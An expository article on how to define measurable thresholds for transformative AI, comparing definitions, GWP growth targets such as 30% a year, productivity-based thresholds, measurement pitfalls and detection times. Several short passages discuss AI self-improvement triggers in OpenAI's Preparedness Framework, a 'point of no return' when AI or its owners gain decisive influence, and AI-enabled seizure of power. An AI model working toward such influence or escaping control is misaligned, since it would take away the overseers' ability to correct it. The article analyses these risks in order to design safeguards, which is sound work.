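# Measurable thresholds for transformative AI based on rates of research and economic growth

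## What a threshold for transformative AI has to specify

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition dates from May 2016, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was making the risks of advanced AI a priority. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) identified those two revolutions as the most important developments in history and argued that AI might bring another change of that size. It forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. The definition does not include a threshold, meaning a stated value of a measured quantity at which AI counts as transformative, and anyone who wants to judge the forecast in 2036 will need one.

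Karnofsky knew that the wording left a lot to judgement and added a longer version with three alternative conditions. AI would qualify if it could, unaided, do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. Finally, it would qualify if surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built on AI drove such a transition directly. Only the condition on jobs and wages contains a number, and it concerns what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. People can judge the other two only in hindsight. Karnofsky conceded that neither the shorter nor the longer version strictly implies the other.

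Transformative AI is defined by its effect, while neighbouring terms are defined by ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, means an intellect far beyond the human level in nearly every field that matters. Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to cover a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, because such a system might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did and still be useless at most human jobs. Conversely, a machine could match people at everything but be too expensive to run to have a noticeable effect on the economy.

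Three years later, in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended size, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, including life expectancy and energy use per person. On those charts, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any change around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

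Later papers have nonetheless defined the term differently. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found the existing definitions ambiguous and proposed a scale based on how irreversible, broad and extreme a change is. AI that permanently alters one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare, is "narrowly transformative" on this scale. AI with effects as broad as electricity's is "transformative", and only AI that matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions is "radically transformative". The scale therefore uses "transformative" for its middle level, whereas Karnofsky used it for the largest changes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) returns to a definition based only on abilities, reserving the term for AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans.

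Differences in wording can move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Growth rates, doubling times and bottlenecks

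Comparisons with the Industrial Revolution usually use economic growth, where it matters whether a threshold refers to a level or a rate. Gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year, is a level. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises from one year to the next. An economy with a steady growth rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3% a year, about 7 years at 10% and about 2.6 years at 30%. The forecasting platform Metaculus quotes an estimate by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra that GWP grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and by roughly 1% a year after the middle of the nineteenth century. These rates imply that the doubling time fell from about 700 years to about 70.

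Whether a period counts as a revolution can depend on whether the threshold measures the total increase in output or the change in its growth rate. Over eighty years, 1% annual growth multiplies output by 2.2, while 3%, which is unremarkable by recent standards, multiplies it by more than ten. The decades since the Second World War easily exceed the Industrial Revolution in how much output grew, but they don't meet a threshold that requires a tenfold rise in the growth rate.

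A bottleneck is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits how fast the whole process can go. For example, a project might take people 100 hours, with 90 spent on work that AI can also do and 10 on work that only people can do. If AI works twice as fast as people, the project takes 55 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. If AI works ten times as fast, the project takes 19 hours, a speedup of 5.3 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 10 hours of human work would remain, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. In general, speeding up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* makes the whole 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

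Bottlenecks also occur between industries. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how a sector with little innovation holds back the sectors that depend on its inventions, which then become bottlenecks for others. The ceiling set by a slow step holds only while that step stays necessary. A firm that learns to run fewer experiments, or to replace them with simulations, raises its ceiling. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews economic models and notes that in them, AI's effect on growth depends on bottlenecks and on how easily one input can substitute for another. A large gain on one task is therefore weak evidence of a large gain in the whole process, so a threshold needs a separate number for each.

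### What a threshold has to fix

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how many decisions a single threshold involves. It tracks AI self-improvement as one of three areas of dangerous capability. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post criticizing the framework, quotes its definition of the Critical level in this area, which either of two developments would meet. The first is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second is AI causing a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

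The speed condition specifies a quantity (the time a model generation takes), a baseline (2024), a multiple (five), a duration (several months) and a cause (the AI itself). The quoted wording does not specify whose laboratory counts, though presumably OpenAI means its own. According to the post, the condition is still not measurable, because OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare one release with another, or put a number on "several". That seems right as far as it goes, since two people could look at the same release history and disagree about whether OpenAI had met the condition, even with all five elements specified.

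The first difficulty with an economic threshold is choosing what to measure. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of a paper on the subject, Korinek responded to the paper's framing by asking "growth in what?" Economists defined gross domestic product (GDP) from a human-centred point of view, so it may be a poor measure of an economy in which much of what is produced is made by machines for other machines. Other candidates are total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, and the pace of AI research. The pace of research can change within one company in a matter of months, whereas gross world product (GWP) changes only once AI has spread through much of the world's production.

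The baseline is the rate one would expect without AI's contribution. Nobody can observe that rate, so the usual substitute is the rate in a fixed year, which is imperfect. Programmers at AI companies were already writing code with AI in 2024, so a 2024 baseline already includes some of AI's contribution. Progress might also have sped up after 2024 because companies bought more chips and hired more researchers, and with a fixed baseline that speedup would be wrongly attributed to AI. For economic thresholds, growth over the previous year can also be misleading after a slump. If output falls from 100 to 80 and recovers to 104 the next year, it has grown by 30% but is only 4% above its old peak. A careful threshold therefore compares output with the highest level of any earlier year.

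The same multiple gives different growth rates from different baselines. A tenfold acceleration from 3% a year gives the 30% that recurs in writing on the subject, while the same acceleration from 1% gives 10%. For the pace of AI progress, OpenAI chose a factor of five and Anthropic a factor of two. Requiring the change to last longer makes a fluke less likely to count, but it also delays the point at which anyone can declare the threshold crossed.

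The choice of which economy to measure can determine whether a threshold is met. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows at 15% a year while the rest of the world grows at 3%. GWP then grows at 6%, which is fast but hardly a break with history. In a forum discussion about GDP as a measure of AI progress, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better metric than GWP, since growth would presumably speed up there first. The same problem arises when measuring laboratories, because one company can pull far ahead while the industry average barely moves.

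Last, a threshold has to specify the link to AI, which the 2016 definition expresses with the word "precipitates". Stein-Perlman's *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* gives an example in which the AI of 2025, with no further progress, would have taken ten years to bring about an industrial-scale transition, and the AI of 2026 takes one. The later AI precipitates the transition, though the earlier AI was capable of it. Whether a system counts as transformative then depends on what else happens in the world, including how soon a better system replaces it. A threshold can avoid this problem by ignoring causes and counting any acceleration, but it would then include a boom that AI had little to do with. It can also refer to what AI could do if people used it wherever it was profitable, but economic statistics don't measure that. Convergence Analysis, a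 research group, similarly distinguishes the date on which someone develops transformative AI from the date on which it transforms society, and Sarma and colleagues treat deployment as a separate stage between the two.

### Settling forecasts, writing history and raising the alarm

People want thresholds for at least three purposes, and no single threshold serves all of them well.

Settling a forecast takes a number that strangers with opposing bets will accept. Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) drew 156 forecasters and a median of February 2039. A companion question asked for the first year in which world real GDP exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level, and its forecast stood at October 2050. The gap of more than eleven years fits the idea that forecasters expect AI to be transformative well before a boom appears in the statistics, but it is only suggestive because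 the two questions may have been answered by different groups. Where no statistic is suitable, forecasters can turn to judges. *Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions so that a "resolution council" could settle them by subjective judgement. This widens the range of questions that can be asked, but everyone has to trust the judges.

Historians can wait to identify a change and can weigh every kind of evidence. They also have reason to date the turning point long before most of the effects. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had yet to happen. Growth figures could not have confirmed this at the time.

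A threshold for taking precautions has to be crossed while precautions can still help. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the relevant date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could come years before growth in gross world product (GWP) accelerates, because new products take time to design, build and sell, and an AI or its owners might gain decisive political influence sooner. The argument requires only that the two dates depend on different abilities and different delays, which gives little reason to expect them to coincide. Kokotajlo does not claim that the point of no return must come first.

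A threshold that works well for forecasting can be met too late for some regulation. In an invented case, a forecasting site asks when GWP will first grow by at least 10% in each of two successive calendar years, according to the World Bank. In January 2031 a laboratory completes a system that can run research projects without human help, and it spends the year using the system to build better ones. Other firms buy access in 2032. Factories that the AI helped to design open over the next two years, and GWP growth rises to 9% in 2034, 12% in 2035 and 15% in 2036. The World Bank publishes the 2036 figure in the middle of 2037, and the forecasting question resolves without dispute. If a government had used the same threshold to trigger compulsory safety tests on such research systems, the tests would begin six and a half years after the first system was completed, when several generations of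 its successors were already at work across the economy.

The features that made the question fair also made it resolve late. Requiring a second year rules out a fluke but adds a year, and relying on official figures adds another six months. Most of the remaining delay comes from choosing GWP as the measure. An earlier trigger means accepting weaker evidence and more false alarms. That is often a sensible trade, because a false alarm ruins a forecasting contest but only causes a testing programme some expense and delay.

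Precision may also matter less for planning than for settling bets. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares advanced AI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can plan around the cloud even though they will never agree on the step at which they entered it. Ord's threshold is deliberately loose, with a doubled global rate of technological progress as one example. Ord chose it because plans that mature after that point would probably be disrupted. The looseness is a problem for a trigger, which has to work near the boundary.

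Sarma and colleagues want observable triggers, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Crossing the second threshold would be a modest change, because research at most doubles in speed if the other half of the work goes no faster. OpenAI's speed condition would be met later. If each model generation takes four weeks and "several months" means four, about four generations would pass before the company could declare the condition met. The same critique of OpenAI's policy faults the research-scientist condition because, by the time it applies, a model can already do AI research better than the best humans. It proposes a halt when AI reaches a two-month time horizon as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, meaning that a system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human two months of working time.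 An outside body could check this trigger without waiting for economic statistics, but it would measure an ability and not directly measure how fast research or the economy was moving.

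## Thresholds set on the growth of economic output

The best-known economic threshold for transformative AI is growth of gross world product (GWP) by 30% a year, about ten times the average rate since 1900. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) called growth above this rate "explosive" and put its probability by 2100 at more than 10%. This estimate combines a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one in three that such AI then produces explosive growth.

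Davidson's threshold counts actual growth, but it builds on a hypothetical threshold from Ajeya Cotra. Metaculus quotes Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would bring growth to 20–30% a year if people used it everywhere it was profitable. An economy growing at 4% could therefore already contain transformative AI in Cotra's sense, with regulation or slow adoption holding back its effects. Davidson's summary of Cotra's definition leaves out the condition that people use the software everywhere it is profitable.

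Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, suggested a lower marker in a podcast interview, transcribed as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025). Mann said in passing that if world economic growth rose from about 3% to more than 10% a year, "something really crazy must have happened". Mann's main test for transformative AI was whether employers who tried it out without knowing it was a machine would then choose to hire it for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

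| Annual growth | Origin of the figure | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | World average since 1900 | 23 years | 1.3 times as large |
| 10% | Mann's marker | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 20% | Lower end of Cotra's range | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold and the upper end of Cotra's range | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

After a decade, an economy growing 30% a year would be more than five times the size of one that started equal but grew 10% a year. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), a shorter companion to the main report, illustrates the pace with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950. With growth ten times as fast, it would have taken seven years.

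### The argument for a tenfold multiple

The case for a 30% threshold assumes that earlier revolutions raised the growth rate about tenfold, that a comparable transition should do the same, and that the world economy now grows by 2–3% a year. A tenfold increase would bring growth to 20–30% a year.

The first premise has only two precedents, and the evidence for the agricultural one is poor. Davidson cites estimates that ten thousand years ago world output took around 3,000 years to double, but warns that the data are highly uncertain and that growth may have been roughly constant between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE. If so, there was no obvious tenfold rise in growth during the farming era.

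The multiple by which growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution depends on the years chosen. Cotra estimates that growth rose from 0.1% a year to 1%, whereas Davidson describes a rise from 0.3% to 3% over a few hundred years. Both are tenfold increases, but going from Cotra's 0.1% to Davidson's 3% would be a thirtyfold increase, and going from Davidson's 0.3% to Cotra's 1% would be about threefold.

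Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, fits the premise badly. In the 1980s and early 1990s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised earlier estimates of British growth downwards. On their figures, total output grew by about 0.7% a year between 1700 and 1760, by 1.3–1.4% in the last two decades of the century, and by just under 2% between 1801 and 1831. The growth rate therefore rose gradually and less than threefold. The older estimates of Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole put growth after 1801 at about 3%, but even that would be less than a fivefold increase in the rate.

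Output per head accelerated even less on Crafts's figures, from about 0.3% a year in the early eighteenth century to about 0.5% in the early nineteenth. But it hardly grew between 1760 and 1780, so using those two decades as the baseline gives an enormous multiple for the same later growth. British output would not have met a tenfold threshold while the Industrial Revolution was happening.

World economic growth eventually rose tenfold or more, but this took far longer and had several causes. Population growth contributed, and Davidson attributes the rise in gross world product (GWP) growth between 1900 and 1960 to poorer countries catching up. People who expect AI to produce the same increase within a few years of its arrival are holding it to a stricter standard than steam power or the factory met.

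It is also unclear why a comparable transition should multiply the growth rate by the same factor. The rise from 0.3% to 3% was also an increase of 2.7 percentage points, and a second increase of that size would bring growth today to just under 6%. The two transitions can also be compared by their total effect. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) reports that living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. With a constant population, an economy growing at 30% would repeat that gain in 11 years, and one growing at 10% would do so in 31. Even at 10%, more than two centuries of improvement would fit into a generation, which seems enough for a transition "comparable to" the industrial one.

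Theories of growth differ on how likely another acceleration is. Davidson notes that most papers on long-run growth explain the Industrial Revolution by a one-off structural change, such as a shift to production methods that needed less land. If that explanation is right, there is less reason to expect the growth rate to multiply again. Davidson gives more weight to theories in which growth feeds on itself. These make a further acceleration more plausible, but they do not imply that it would stop at a factor of ten.

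The last premise, about current growth, is the easiest to check, but it makes the threshold depend on a rate that can change. Output per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year, and ten times that is 20%. Davidson also sees at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only about every fifty years. That is growth of 1.4% a year, and a tenfold acceleration would bring it to only 14%.

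History is therefore good reason to think that growth rates can change greatly, but not a reason to choose 30% in particular. The stronger argument for such a high threshold is that fewer ordinary events can raise growth to that level.

### Recoveries, booms and catastrophes

Recovery from a war can bring growth close to Cotra's range without new technology. In Angus Maddison's historical series, German output fell by about two-thirds between 1944 and 1946, then grew by about 18% a year from 1947 to 1950. Output did not regain its 1944 level until the mid-1950s, so a threshold that compares output with its highest earlier level excludes the 1947–1950 recovery.

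Such a rule does not exclude China, which grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1978, with peaks of about 15% in 1984 and 14% in 2007. China did this largely by moving workers out of farming and adopting technology that richer countries already had. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) found that abnormally fast growth rarely persists, so requiring several years above the threshold would exclude many such episodes, though not China's. Because a country can grow this fast by catching up with richer ones, Mann's 10% is a poor marker for a single country, though a reasonable one for the world.

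A small country with a new oil field can pass even a 30% threshold. Guyana began pumping offshore oil at the end of 2019, and its economy grew by more than 40% in 2020, more than 60% in 2022, and more than 30% in each of the next two years. It therefore passes a test that requires 30% growth, a new peak and several years in a row. But Guyana has fewer than a million people, and its extra output in 2022 was less than 0.01% of GWP. Using the world total avoids the false alarms from both China and Guyana, but it also makes a real AI boom that starts in one country harder to detect.

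A boom in data centres is harder to exclude, because it is worldwide and AI does cause it. GDP includes investment, so building a data centre and filling it with chips adds to output even if its AI never earns anything. In the 2025 interview, Mann said the industry's capital spending was about $300 billion a year worldwide and roughly doubling annually. After four more doublings, it would reach $4.8 trillion. The increase in the fourth year alone, $2.4 trillion, would add about two percentage points to the growth of a world economy that produced roughly $115 trillion in 2025, if it displaced no other spending. World growth would then be about 5%, before counting anything the AI produced.

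Much larger investment would have to displace other spending. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a collection of published estimates, reports that Epoch AI's GATE model puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at about $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. The world could not have added that much production in a year, so most of the money would have had to come from consumption and other investment. A construction boom alone is therefore unlikely to produce 30% growth, although it could mislead anyone using a 5% growth threshold. A threshold on consumption would avoid this problem, but the economy would cross it later.

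Growth thresholds can miss transformative AI when it does harm. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) plots world GDP per head in the futures described by five studies. One of those futures is human extinction, after which no one would measure output. A lesser catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, would probably lower output, and a small group could use AI to seize power without changing output much. These outcomes would be at least as momentous as the Industrial Revolution, but none of them would push growth above a threshold. The absence of 30% world growth would therefore be only weak evidence that nothing transformative had happened, even though reaching that rate would be strong evidence that something had.

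### Free services, quality and falling prices

Even a benign transformation might not appear fully in GDP, which values goods and services at market prices and so gives little or no weight to free ones. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that current GDP measures miss both free digital goods and quality improvements in personalised services.

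For example, a couple might pay a lawyer $500 to draft a will. If they draft it instead with a chatbot to which they already subscribe, that $500 of legal services disappears from GDP, though they still have a will. Their consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, has grown. Statisticians could correct for this by recording the same product at a lower price, but they would have to know what people use chatbots for and how good the results are. Economists who forecast AI's effects rarely try to estimate this increase in surplus. Of the fourteen forecasts in Cunningham's table, only one has an entry under consumer surplus.

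When a product's price falls rapidly, measured growth also depends on which year's prices statisticians use. Suppose an economy produces $95 billion of ordinary goods and $5 billion of AI services. A year later, the output and prices of ordinary goods are unchanged, while the quantity of AI services has risen twentyfold and their price has fallen by 90%.

- At the first year's prices, AI services have risen from $5 billion to $100 billion. Total output has gone from $100 billion to $195 billion, which is growth of 95%.
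- At the second year's prices, AI services have risen from $0.5 billion to $10 billion. Total output has gone from $95.5 billion to $105 billion, which is growth of 10%.

The United States takes the geometric mean of the two ratios, known as a Fisher index, and would report growth of 46%. Countries in the European Union value each year's output at the previous year's prices and would report 95%. The example is extreme, but a 30% threshold is meant for extreme conditions, in which the choice of formula can determine whether measured growth crosses it. A forecasting question or law that uses such a threshold should therefore specify the index.

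Over several years, falling prices can also reduce the share of spending that goes to the fastest-growing goods. This matters because overall growth is approximately the average of growth in each part of the economy, weighted by its share of spending. If AI-related goods make up a tenth of spending and everything else grows at 3%, their output has to rise by about 270% in a year for the whole economy to grow by 30%. If they make up half of spending, a rise of 57% is enough. Korinek expects that computers and robots may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. If people then spend more of their income on what remains scarce, slow growth in those sectors will increasingly determine overall growth.

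### Growth rates in recent scenarios and forecasts

Most economists' forecasts are far below any of these thresholds. The estimates in Cunningham's table, published between 2023 and 2025, range from Daron Acemoglu's extra 0.07 percentage points a year to the 30% growth that GATE predicts by 2035 under its default settings. Ten of the fourteen are 1.5 points or less. The table mixes estimates of output and productivity, and of the United States and Europe, so small differences mean little, but the largest estimate is more than 400 times the smallest.

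Much of the difference between growth forecasts comes from assumptions about how much work AI will do. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In GATE, AI can take over most tasks within two decades. In a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation within twenty years leads to 18% growth, a little below Cotra's range. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years and cites uncertainty about the model itself.

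*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) runs a range of assumptions through a single model of the US economy. Growth in 2030 is 2.0% without AI, 2.4% in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial scenario and 15.4% in the extreme scenario, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. The paper describes the extreme scenario as transformative, though its growth rate is about half of Davidson's threshold. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the scenarios to a general audience, gives a doubling time of 4.5 years for the extreme scenario and says the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

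These scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Their model may understate growth in the most extreme scenarios. It leaves out advances in robotics and some of the ways automation and research reinforce each other, so AI's effect on innovation adds very little by 2030. But it also leaves out catastrophes, financial crises and politics.

Forecasters mostly expect single-digit growth even if AI becomes very capable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and several hundred other people between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected US growth of about 2.5%. The survey also described a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. The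 economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% interval from 1.0% to 7.0%. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the AI experts' median was higher, at 5.3%, and that growth in the post-war American boom averaged about 4%.

These answers are harder to dismiss than earlier ones. Davidson had discounted an older survey of growth experts partly because its organisers never mentioned advanced AI as a possible cause of explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute described such AI in detail, and the economists still expected growth nowhere close to 10%. They cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and the lack of precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. The last reason is the weakest, because advanced economies have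 never had machines that could replace most of their workers.

Participants on Metaculus expect larger effects. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 174 participants collectively gave a 58% chance of growth of at least 30% in any of the fifteen years after human-level AI. In *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual* (2024), 32 participants gave a median growth forecast of 9.4%, with a one-in-four chance of more than 23%. The two forecasts are compatible if growth takes more than five years to build up after the AI arrives.

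## Thresholds set on productivity growth

An economy can grow without better technology if people work more hours or firms buy more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises only when the economy produces more from the same inputs. A boom in data-centre construction could therefore mislead anyone who watches output alone, but a threshold on TFP growth removes most of its effect.

### Growth accounting

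Economists calculate TFP growth with a method called growth accounting, which Robert Solow introduced in 1957. In its simplest form, it assumes that output *Y* depends on capital *K*, labour *L* and TFP *A* as follows:

Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

If markets are competitive, α equals capital's share of total income and 1 − α equals labour's share. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

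ln Y = ln A + α ln K + (1 − α) ln L

Over a year, the change in a logarithm is approximately a growth rate, so:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth)

Statisticians have figures for everything in this equation except TFP growth, which they calculate by subtraction. The remainder includes the effect of new technology, but also economies of scale, shifts of resources towards more efficient firms, and any errors in the other figures.

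In *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports that the output of private businesses outside farming rose by 2.6% in 2025. Capital input rose by 2.7%, and labour input, which counts both hours worked and changes in the workforce's skills, rose by 1.1%. The published figures imply a capital share of about 0.38, so capital contributed 0.38 × 2.7 = 1.0 percentage points of growth and labour contributed 0.62 × 1.1 = 0.7 points. Subtracting both from 2.6 leaves 0.9 points for growth in total factor productivity (TFP). The BLS, which works from unrounded data, gives 0.8%.

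Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is simpler to calculate and appears every quarter, but it also rises when workers get more equipment. Of the 2.2% growth in 2025, the BLS attributes 0.9 percentage points to extra capital per hour, 0.4 to a more skilled workforce and 0.8 to TFP.

### Three to five times the historical average

In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal define transformative AI as AI that causes a sustained rise in total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they think such growth could come from radically new goods and production processes, or from a change in which inputs are scarce.

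The definition specifies the quantity and roughly the multiple, but not which years to average or how long a sustained rise must last. "At least three to five" could also mean a minimum of three or a minimum of five. The same three economists, Agrawal and colleagues, also used a definition based on ability. For a conference in September 2025, they asked participants to imagine millions of AI systems as capable as the most brilliant people and 10 to 100 times as fast. Such systems might still not raise productivity growth enough to meet the first definition. In a paper for the conference, the economist Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit how much even unlimited machine intelligence could speed up innovation.

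The accounting equation shows what the productivity threshold implies for living standards. Suppose TFP has been growing by 1% a year and capital's share is one third. If the economy invests a steady fraction of its output, capital eventually grows at the same rate as output. Replacing capital growth with output growth in the equation and rearranging gives:

growth of output per worker = TFP growth / (1 − capital's share)

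TFP growth of 1% leads to 1.5% growth in output per worker. Tripling TFP growth to 3% raises this to 4.5%, and multiplying it by five, to 5%, raises it to 7.5%. The full effect takes decades because capital accumulates gradually. Immediately after a tripling, capital per worker would still be growing by 1.5% a year and contributing half a percentage point, so output per worker would grow by only 3.5%.

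These rates are far below 30%. With the same capital share, output per worker could grow by 30% a year only if TFP grew by 20% a year, twenty times the assumed baseline. AI could therefore meet the threshold set by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors without meeting Davidson's. The Brynjolfsson threshold is still demanding. At 4.5% a year, output per worker would take 68 years to repeat its twentyfold gain since the Industrial Revolution, and at 7.5% it would take 41. So even the lower threshold is a defensible reading of "comparable".

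A larger capital share would bring the two thresholds closer together. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0% in that quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. If the remaining 47% all went to capital, TFP growth of 3–5% would eventually produce 5.7–9.4% growth in output per worker. If capital's share were 90%, TFP growth of 3% would be enough for output per worker to grow by 30%.

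A TFP threshold could miss rapid growth caused by AI. Chips and software are capital, so if AI systems replaced most workers, firms could expand by buying more of them, and growth accounting would attribute the extra output to capital. With a capital share of 0.95, output per worker would eventually grow by 20% a year even if TFP growth stayed at 1%. An economy could then grow faster than any large economy ever has without crossing the TFP threshold.

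### The American record

The threshold also depends on which period is used for the historical average. In the United States, labour productivity grew by more than 3% a year from the Second World War until the early 1970s, according to Brookings' *Machines of mind*. Growth then slowed sharply, revived in the 1990s as computers spread, and slowed again in the 2000s. TFP followed a similar path. The table's figures since 1990 are from the BLS, and the two earlier ones are approximate.

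| Period | TFP growth per year | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | about 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 1973–1990 | about 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

If the baseline is 2007–2019, tripling TFP growth would bring it to 1.8%, slightly less than the United States sustained for 25 years after World War II. Few people would compare that prosperous period with the invention of farming. If the baseline is the post-war boom, tripling would require 6%. The average of all the periods in the table, weighted by their length, is about 1.2%, which gives a tripling threshold of 3.5%. A long average like this is the safest baseline because nobody can lower the threshold by picking a weak decade.

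Recent growth is well below that. TFP grew by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The BLS has not yet published its annual TFP figure for 2026, but its labour productivity figures run to the third quarter. After a weak start to the year, labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in that quarter, and was 2.1% higher than in the same quarter of 2025 (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

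AI probably explains little of this improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity was still small and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI. It also noted that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, roughly estimated that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to US labour productivity since 2019, according to Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That is roughly a tenth of the extra labour productivity that the United States has gained by growing at 2.2% instead of 1.5%. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov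 was more pessimistic. He found that TFP contributed nothing to the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 and fell in early 2026, though he spoke in July, before the stronger third quarter.

The clearest sign of an effect from AI is in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But the sector produces only about a twentieth of American output, so even an extra ten percentage points of productivity growth there would add about half a point to the national figure.

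### How long it would take to detect a tripling

Annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) varies so much that one year of high growth proves little. The FRED series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows growth of 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022, 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Only the 2021 figure would pass a threshold of three times 1%, but it reflects the recovery from the pandemic, and TFP fell the next year.

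The standard deviation of these five figures, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, is 1.8 percentage points. Averaging over *n* years reduces the typical error to 1.8/√*n*. Suppose TFP growth rises by *d* points and someone wants a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real rise 80% of the time. The number of years needed is approximately:

n = (2.49 × 1.8 / d)²

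A rise from 1% to 3%, where *d* is 2, would take about five years to detect. A rise from 1% to 5% would take two years. If the standard deviation were 1 point, as it might be without a pandemic, the rise to 3% would also take about two years to detect.

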